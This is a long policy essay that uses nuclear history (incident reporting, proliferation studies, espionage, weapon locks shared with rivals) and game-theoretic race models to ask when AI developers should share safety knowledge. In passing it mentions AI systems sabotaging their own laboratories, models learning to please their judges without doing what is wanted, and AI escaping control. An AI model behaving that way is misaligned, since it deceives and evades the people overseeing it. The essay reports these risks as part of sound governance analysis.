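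These reports are "restricted" unless the country concerned asks for "confidential", in which case only named recipients get them. *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, by Bilic Zabric and Zahradka, lists the intended users as regulators, plant staff, manufacturers and researchers in the field. The public doesn't get the reports but can read digests of their lessons. One digest, PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*, draws on 246 reports from 2015 to 2017. That is about 82 a year from an industry with more than 400 reactors, so countries either choose carefully what to report or leave a good deal out. National coordinators also discuss events in person, and they heard more than 20 presentations on recent ones at a meeting described in the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

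The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and NEA introduced in 1990, is fully public. It rates events from 1 to 7 so that journalists and the public can tell a minor fault from a disaster such as Chernobyl or Fukushima, both rated 7, but engineers learn almost nothing from a rating about how to prevent another accident.

Power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. It sends teams of experienced staff from other companies' plants to visit a power station, watch people work and give its managers a confidential report. The theory is that staff will admit more to visiting colleagues if the report won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible but hard to test from outside. Confidentiality also means that people living near the plant can't check whether the company fixed what the visitors found.

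The public arrangements thus contain little technical detail, and the detailed ones have a closed membership. This confidentiality has little to do with weapons, unlike the confidentiality rules for IAEA inspectors. "Restricted" was the OECD's routine classification, and the operators' association keeps reports confidential to encourage candour. An AI agency could likewise have reason to keep an incident report from the public even if the report would not help an attacker.

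### Did peaceful nuclear help spread weapons?

The case against openness rests mainly on the sale of reactors, a much larger kind of sharing. James Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the United States refused to transfer any nuclear technology between 1946 and 1954. It then began selling reactors under conditions meant to keep their use peaceful, such as international monitoring. Other suppliers followed.

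In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements from the second half of the twentieth century in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes later and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains people and supplies equipment, so a bomb looks cheaper and more achievable when a government later feels endangered. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

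Fuhrmann argued that training scientists and supplying ordinary reactors raised the risk, as did sharing obviously sensitive technologies. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a narrower result in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. The programme gives member states equipment, training and advice on subjects from cancer treatment to uranium mining. Brown and Kaplow compared the help each country had received with decisions to pursue nuclear weapons since 1972. They found a link between pursuing weapons and receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which means producing reactor fuel and treating it after use.

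Acton ranks enrichment, which concentrates uranium-235, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, as the most sensitive nuclear technologies because both can produce the material needed for a bomb. Reactors are less sensitive, although they make the plutonium that reprocessing extracts.

Both studies are harder to interpret because governments choose what help to ask for. A government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to request a reactor, and the request would then reflect its intentions rather than cause them. Controlling for military threats and wealth reduces this problem, but researchers can't measure a government's private ambitions. Few countries have started a weapons programme, so changing one disputed date or reclassifying one case can shift the results. Signed agreements are also a crude measure of help, since some led to large construction projects and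 others to very little.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, challenged the wider claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical ability, but they also attract foreign scrutiny and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions, for example if it depends on imported fuel. Help may also have encouraged restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can expect access to peaceful technology in return, so refusing help might have left the IAEA with fewer places to inspect.

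The finding about fuel-cycle help is the more persuasive of the two because there are few steps between receiving that help and building a weapon. It supports withholding particular technologies, but it gives no reason to think that a warning about faulty shutdown rods would help anyone build a bomb.

### Spies and the date of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, which two spies had supplied independently. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's workforce but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were physicists, so keeping the Oak Ridge staff ignorant did not stop them.

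The historian David Holloway estimated that without this intelligence the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen material and laboriously checked it all, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an expert's judgment rather than a calculation, but a gain of two or three years is believable because checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one.

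The design was particularly valuable because it also weakened a separate barrier, Western control of uranium ore. Western governments had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a much more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides, and the spies provided it. Even a two-year difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans.

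Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the United States itself released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb project had worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought an approved account would make clear what people could discuss and prevent worse leaks. The report left out the most technical secrets, but Gordin thinks Groves's critics were still more right than wrong, because Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for new staff. This suggests that a published account can help a rival even without detailed instructions.

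If Holloway is right, keeping the bomb's design perfectly secret would have delayed a state with excellent physicists by about two or three years. Secrecy has probably achieved more against weaker states. Acton counts more than 70 states with significant nuclear activities, of which 15 operate enrichment or reprocessing plants. Cost partly explains why so few do, since even a state with stolen designs would probably have to spend several hundred million dollars to enrich uranium on a useful scale. But Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology taken from Urenco, a European company, which suggests that the designs were worth guarding. Urenco's lawful customers in France and the United States run its machines as sealed "black boxes", without learning the classified details.

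### How far the comparison goes

Reactor safety and bomb design are mostly separate subjects, so a report on a faulty valve is nearly useless to a weapons programme. There is limited overlap, however. The physics that made Oak Ridge safe is also used in making bombs, and Acton notes that some computer programs for modelling reactors might be adaptable to weapons studies. Some safety devices are also part of the weapon itself, such as permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

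Safety and capability may overlap much more in AI than in nuclear technology, as they did in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Attackers can also use methods for finding a model's weaknesses. An agency that copied nuclear practice and treated all safety information as harmless could therefore reveal more than it intended. If it treated everything as a possible weapons secret, it could keep safety knowledge from the people who need it, as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

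Commercial rivalry is also stronger in AI than in nuclear power. A power station in Finland doesn't lose customers when it tells one in Japan about a cracked pipe, and both would suffer if an accident anywhere turned the public against nuclear power. AI developers sell competing products to the same customers, so a developer that gives an honest account of a failure could reveal a training method or lose a contract.

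The value of stealing AI secrets depends on where progress comes from. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a stolen idea won't help a rival that lacks chips if developers advance mainly by training larger models with more computing power, but that a single spy could help a rival close much of the gap if they advance through a few simple insights.

The same work quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein on when a scientific field might reasonably adopt secrecy: when others are unlikely to discover the information independently, when its possible harms are large compared with its benefits, and when control can work. He warns that controls are slow to go away once introduced. Information about the fault in the RBMK's control rods met none of these conditions. The bomb's design met the condition about harm and, for a few years, perhaps the one about control. An alignment technique that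 also makes models more capable is harder to classify, because publishing it could prevent an accident in one laboratory and help another build a system it can't control.

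## When have rival states given each other safety technology?

Rivals find it harder to share a safety device inside a nuclear weapon than a power station's accident report. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. American engineers developed it around 1960, when the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe. Officials worried that a disobedient officer, a host government or an invading army might use the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks fitted to all American nuclear weapons in Europe.

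The United States also had a reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans as surely as an ordered one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, intended partly for Soviet officials. A Soviet engineer could learn from the speech that a weapon can be made useless without a code, and that the Americans thought this worth doing.

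That was enough to be useful because the earliest locks were little more than combination locks with three or four digits, and Soviet engineers knew how to make locks and switches. They could also build their own version without worrying that the Americans had hidden something in it. It is hard to know how much the speech influenced the locks the Soviet Union later developed, since its engineers might well have had the same idea without it.

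### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, asked in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why the United States helped some rivals secure their nuclear weapons and refused others. He compared American decisions about the Soviet Union with later ones about Russia, China and Pakistan. In each case an accident or theft would have endangered Americans too, so a shared interest in safety cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

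One possible explanation is political risk. A president who helps a rival keep its bombs safe may seem to approve of them, and opponents at home can accuse the president of giving away secrets. Another explanation is proliferation risk, since the help might improve the rival's weapons or encourage other countries to build their own in the hope of similar treatment. Both risks clearly mattered to officials. But if political risk were the only explanation, the 1962 speech would be very surprising, because relations with Moscow had seldom been worse.

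Ding argues that whether help is feasible also depends on how complex the technology is. If a device is simple, the helper can explain the principle and leave the rest to the other side's engineers. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, attribute the Soviet exchange partly to the early locks being simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. A complex device requires long cooperation between experts, which is hard for rivals to arrange and gives each side more chances to learn things it shouldn't.

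The locks became much more complex. Later American versions use codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Some encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly. Parts of the system are deep inside the warhead so that a thief can't cut the lock off. Explaining how to fit one would therefore require discussing the warhead around it, and explaining a better lock would probably reveal more of the warhead's design.

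### What a written description leaves out

Complex technologies also depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down. A cook can follow a bread recipe exactly and still produce a bad loaf, because the recipe doesn't convey how the dough should feel. Engineers likewise learn by practice which instrument readings to distrust and which small departures from a procedure matter. They may not think to mention these things, or even realize they know them. A newcomer usually learns them by working alongside someone experienced.

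In 1981, a Chinese vice premier asked Louis Rosen, who directed a large particle accelerator at the Los Alamos laboratory, how China could catch up with Western science. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Rosen advised sending hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year, to absorb how the work was done. The vice premier asked whether Los Alamos would take some of them, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree.

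Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. In his account, long contact worked well for one kind of safety technology, the measurement and accounting of nuclear material. A country that doesn't know how much plutonium it has cannot tell when some is missing. Starting in 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists in these methods, and by July 1994 five had completed extended visits to the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had earlier spent a year at Rosen's accelerator. The group became the foundation of China's system for safeguarding nuclear material and first applied its accounting methods at the country's two nuclear power plants.

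These methods are complex enough to need long training, but teaching them does not require explaining how a warhead works. The exchange therefore had one of the difficulties Ding describes, the need for long contact, but largely avoided exposing weapons secrets.

### Russia after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russian nuclear institutes ran short of money, and the American government feared that weapons, materials or scientists would end up elsewhere. Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992. American and Russian scientists began working together directly, and from 1994 the two governments ran a joint programme on the safety and security of warheads. The governments agreed in advance what the scientists could discuss and concentrated on procedures and general techniques, so neither side had to hand over specific designs.

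This is the strongest evidence that rivals can share complex safety technology, though the circumstances made sharing easier. Russia was much less hostile than the Soviet Union had been in 1962, and the danger of theft was obvious. The two sides also had less to learn from each other about bombs, because the Americans had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviets 715. Hecker says they worked together as peers for this reason. China had conducted only about 45 tests, so an American explaining a warhead lock to a Chinese designer might have given away much more.

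Early contact between scientists also seems to have led to further cooperation. Hecker reports that in Russia, joint work on basic science opened the way to more sensitive subjects. Scientists who have spent a month together on a physics experiment know which of their counterparts are competent and which keep trying to steer the conversation towards secrets.

### China

China asked for help with permissive action links in 1982, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited its nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew brought the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

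The legal reason was open to dispute. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, but its ban on helping others make them covers only states that had not tested one before 1967, and China had tested in 1964. The United States had also worked around legal limits with France in the 1970s, using what officials called "negative guidance". French scientists described their own work on the locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This revealed less than an explanation would have, although someone who keeps asking questions can still learn a great deal this way.

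China's weapons probably needed the help. Hecker and colleagues concluded in a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep it safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the ordinary explosive inside goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash or fire. Hecker and colleagues also suggested that Russia might by then have helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal had protected American secrets without keeping the technology from China.

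In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the headquarters of China's weapons laboratory at Mianyang. Their hosts wanted to cooperate on basic science and on making weapons safer. Hecker recommended starting with science to build trust, and included weapons safety among the subjects for cooperation. The State Department was more cautious and limited the programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and an oversight group from six parts of the government had to keep the scientists' contacts in line with American policy. Most officials involved worried about spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories held workshops, and in Beijing in June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material, but the Americans lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

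The officials had some reason to worry. The Chinese scientists had told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. During the week of his visit, their laboratory conducted a test without his knowledge. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, it demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. These warheads later enabled China to build missiles that carry several warheads each. China also made its weapons safer, and says that in July 1996 it demonstrated an explosive that resists accidental detonation. But the same series of tests produced lighter, smaller and safer warheads, and an American who helped with one of these aims could easily have helped with the others.

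The programme ended after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the intelligence agencies. It agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and had probably sped up its work on future weapons, but thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety before abandoning them. The government ignored this advice. Hecker notes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

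When Hecker began trying to revive the programme in 2004, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme. Work with China's civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. By 2026 official engagement on nuclear security had also stopped, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially near Beijing that July.

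### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. The United States considered offering Pakistan permissive action links, which lock a weapon against unauthorized use, but decided that it could not legally do so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle than with China, because it recognizes only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

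RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American officials also objected because they feared better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. A government that keeps its warheads in pieces because it doesn't trust its officers may assemble them once it has locks it can rely on. The weapons would then be harder to misuse but quicker to fire in a crisis.

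Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let the Americans disable the weapon. This suspicion was hard to remove, because Pakistani engineers would have had to examine the lock closely and the Americans would have had to let them. Instead, the United States secretly spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own locks.

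### How much four cases can show

Ding's explanation fits the broad pattern. The United States could describe a simple lock in a speech, shared more complex techniques with Russia through years of contact, and refused China and Pakistan, with which it had less contact. RAND similarly concludes that the lack of earlier engagement hindered help to China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it.

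But Hecker's account of China makes it harder to separate complexity and contact from politics. By 1994 the American and Chinese weapons scientists had met repeatedly and wanted to continue. Their contact remained limited because officials in Washington restricted it, mostly out of fear of espionage, and then a political scandal ended it. The 1982 refusal seems to have been made on legal grounds, before American experts had a chance to work out how much they could safely explain.

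There are also only four cases, and all concern one country's decisions about one family of technologies. The locks grew more complex as the law changed over the same decades. McNaughton spoke in 1962 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so the treaty might explain part of what looks like an effect of complexity. The Russian case counts against a purely legal explanation, but Russia also differed from China in its experience with weapons and in how much the Americans feared theft. Other exchanges may still be secret, and with so few cases, one newly declassified transfer could change the pattern.

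The cases are better evidence that states can share safety technology with rivals than of how often they do. They show that a state can help a hostile rival control its weapons, and they give plausible reasons why this becomes harder when an explanation requires long contact. An AI agency can't use them to determine when a technology is too complex to share.

### Principles and access in AI

Some AI safety knowledge resembles the 1962 speech. A developer can explain in a sentence that test questions should be kept out of training data because a model that has seen the answers will score misleadingly high. The basic idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback can be explained in a page. But doing it well takes data, computing power and people experienced enough to tell when the model is learning to please its judges without doing what they want, and a written explanation conveys little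 of that experience.

Bucknall and colleagues compared how suitable four areas of AI safety work are for cooperation between rivals. They considered written protocols and research on verifying claims about AI systems the easier two. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. Verification carries some risk, because inspectors who visit a data centre to check its computing power might also learn about its security. Shared infrastructure and evaluations were harder. Two countries can write test questions together at limited risk, but if they test a model together, each may need privileged access to the other's testing systems and perhaps to the model itself. Either side could use that access to tamper with the systems or the model.

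This ranking is broadly consistent with Ding's argument, but simplicity doesn't protect secrets in AI as reliably as it did with the early locks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction to find out what a model can do at its best. It is far easier to explain than a combination lock, yet anyone who hears it can use it to improve a model's performance. An agency would therefore have to consider both how hard a method is to explain and what a recipient could do with it.

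Complexity may also be less of an obstacle when the knowledge can be put into software. Government AI safety institutes from several countries ran a joint pilot test with Inspect and Moonshot, evaluation platforms built in Britain and Singapore. A user can run such a program without spending a year with its authors, and the same is true of the published FAR.AI lie detector. A laboratory adapting the detector to a very different model might still need help from people who had built such a detector, and those people would probably have to learn something about the model in order to help.

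RAND recommends that American and Chinese experts meet before they need to exchange anything sensitive, and that they favour topics such as risk management and incident reporting over technical methods. This would avoid most of the risk of leaking capability knowledge, but it would give the experts little practice working on an AI model together. Russian and American weapons scientists had gained practice working together through joint experiments before they turned to warhead safety.

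## Does sharing safety knowledge make a technology race safer?

A state that gives a rival a safety device cannot control what the rival does with the extra safety. A laboratory with a better way of catching sabotage by its own AI system could continue at the same pace and have fewer accidents, or it could decide that the system is now safe enough to release a month early. Economists call the second response risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a precaution has made an activity safer.

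Researchers study such choices with game theory, which works out what competitors would do if each pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, which may fit real laboratories badly. But the models help identify when sharing would help and when it would backfire.

### What competitors know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a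 rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

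*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 67 percent. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls by half, they take every precaution and the chance is zero.

Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind.

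In this model, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge if teams are less hostile and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With *e* and *µ* both at 0.5, for example, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

These results concern information about capabilities, such as how well a rival's unreleased AI system performs, not safety methods. Every team in the model already knows how to be perfectly safe but finds it slow, so no team has a safety method to teach another. The model therefore gives a laboratory some reason to keep its test scores secret but no reason to withhold an alignment technique. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and reducing enmity always lowers the danger in their model. In practice,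 the two kinds of information can be hard to separate, because a report on how an unreleased system failed may also reveal how capable it is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

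where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into a victory. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when *m* is 10. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and cutting corners gains a state less. In their main simulation, which has high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal comes into view.

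The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A believable account of the real Soviet numbers might have calmed the Americans. But the United States learned of its mistake in 1961 and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance explains only part of the build-up.

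Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can contribute to a disaster. This case is closer to loss of control in AI, where a laboratory in second place can also have an accident. The danger rises because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. The leader in such a race has a direct interest in how careful the laggard is.

In both of these models, competitors choose their safety level once. If they can watch and respond to each other over time, information has another use, because a laboratory can agree to slow down for as long as it sees its rival doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. When each firm's newest AI models stay hidden for a while, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before the other notices.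 At moderate levels of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough. The delay may be long if, as Kokotajlo guesses, new capabilities stay secret for months.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings. In its model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Instant publication slows them to the same pace as the speed limit, because no laboratory can get ahead and each one's research makes every laboratory's systems more dangerous, including its own.

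This argument supports sharing exactly the knowledge that nonproliferation would restrict. It holds only under strict conditions, and Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves some research out and reaches foreign rivals. The model also assumes that the catastrophe is an AI system escaping control and that the number of laboratories is fixed, so the 4 percent figure leaves out the new developers that publishing everything would bring in and the help it would give people who want to misuse AI.

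### When a safety gain turns into speed

The models described so far assume that safety methods stay the same. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe asked in a 2022 working paper what happens when a method improves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their answer. Each company trades safety against performance, and a better alignment technique lets it have more of either. If companies keep building systems of the same performance, those systems become safer. But a company that expects its rivals to build more powerful systems has reason to build one too, and the added risk can cancel the entire safety gain.

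Seat belts encourage some risk-taking, but usually not enough to cancel their benefit. AI companies have a stronger reason than drivers to take more risk when safety improves, because a competitor may win the market if they don't. The companies would also bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

The safety gain is more likely to survive if companies have no practical way to increase performance further. A company that already uses all its chips on the most powerful system it can build cannot easily turn extra safety into extra power, so it ends up with a safer system. A company that has been holding back for safety can still speed up, so a small improvement in safety may do no good. Companies with the least concern for safety may therefore benefit most from receiving a safety method. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety method could also help researchers invent more powerful systems,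 which would let even these companies take some more risk.

In this model a safety improvement can raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found the same effect in a different kind of race. In their model, two states slowly gain knowledge of a dangerous technology, which has three levels. At each turn a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the third level can no longer cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* again stands for enmity.

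In the low-enmity example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. Both states wait if deploying the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard then catches up, both deploy the weaker version. If the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Suppose somebody shares a method that cuts the risk of a single deployment from 21 percent to 16 percent. With the example's other values unchanged, the chance that the whole race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, because both states stop waiting. Further improvements would bring it down again, but only to about 5 percent at the lowest deployment risk the example allows. The jump is so large partly because the states have only a few options. Real developers might speed up gradually, which would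 make the increase smaller.

Sharing safety knowledge is more likely to help when enmity is high. States that are desperate to win will deploy their most powerful version even when it is very risky, so making it safer lowers the risk without changing their behaviour. Stafford and colleagues contrast this with fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided fielding partly for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to deploy weapons that are still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers should sometimes wait until a method makes a large difference before sharing it, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

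This advice is awkward for an agency because it implies giving small improvements freely to the most reckless developers and more carefully to cautious ones. The agency would also need to know which developers are holding back because of the danger, and a developer could exaggerate its recklessness to get help.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about safety progress. In their model, AI is safe up to a certain level of capability. This safe level rises at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. Firms risk a shared disaster only while the leading firm is above the safe level. They can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the safe level. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth by doing it.

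In the simplest version, the disaster risk is a constant *λ* whenever the leader is above the safe level. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not stable. In between, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

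In an invented example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.6. When *g* is 0.3, the limits are 0.7 and 1.4, so the firms race. When *g* rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes the stable outcome. But if *g* stays at 0.8 and a safety method lowers *λ* to 0.1, the firms go back to racing, because being above the safe level no longer deters them enough.

The purpose of a safety method may therefore matter as much as how well it works. An alignment technique that stays reliable on more capable models raises the safe level and reduces what developers lose by waiting. An emergency measure that limits the damage from a model nobody can trust makes developers less afraid to build one, which gives them less reason to slow down. The measure could still be worth sharing because it limits that damage. The two-firm model also assumes that both firms benefit equally from safety progress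 and do nothing to produce it, so it leaves out any decision to share.

There is little evidence about how people behave in a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

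If people compensate for risk, players facing a lower maximum risk should have chosen unsafe development more often. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, the comparison they had planned in advance. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

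This is mild evidence against strong risk compensation, and it suggests that a laboratory's fear of falling behind may matter more than its estimate of the danger. But the players risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also compared groups given different levels of risk, whereas a newly shared safety method would lower the risk partway through a race. Failing to find an effect in a few hundred people doesn't show that a company's board would ignore a safety improvement worth billions of dollars.

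Even if developers do not compensate, safety work may achieve less than slowing down. In Gan's model, racing laboratories normally use 5 percent of their computing power for safety. Forcing all of them to use 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent under the common speed limit. These figures come from a scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that an agency should not treat shared safety methods as a substitute for an agreement on pace.

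### Trading technology for restraint

Sharing could help bring about such an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up the race for one powerful technology. The race ends with "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows how many ordinary discoveries it will take to get there.

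In each period a state decides whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery, which has some chance of being the final one, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Discoveries are also useful in themselves, especially to a state whose rival lacks them. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.

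No court or police force holds either side to the agreement. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both sides race from then on. The leader keeps sharing because a race would bring more accidents and the leader might lose it. The laggard stays out of research because it keeps receiving useful technology without paying to develop it. It also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, since the leader has already tested everything it shares.

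Sharing technology can make the bargain enforce itself in cases where cash payments would fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. If the leader paid cash and kept its discoveries, its lead would grow every year until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume racing while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so they would never make the deal.

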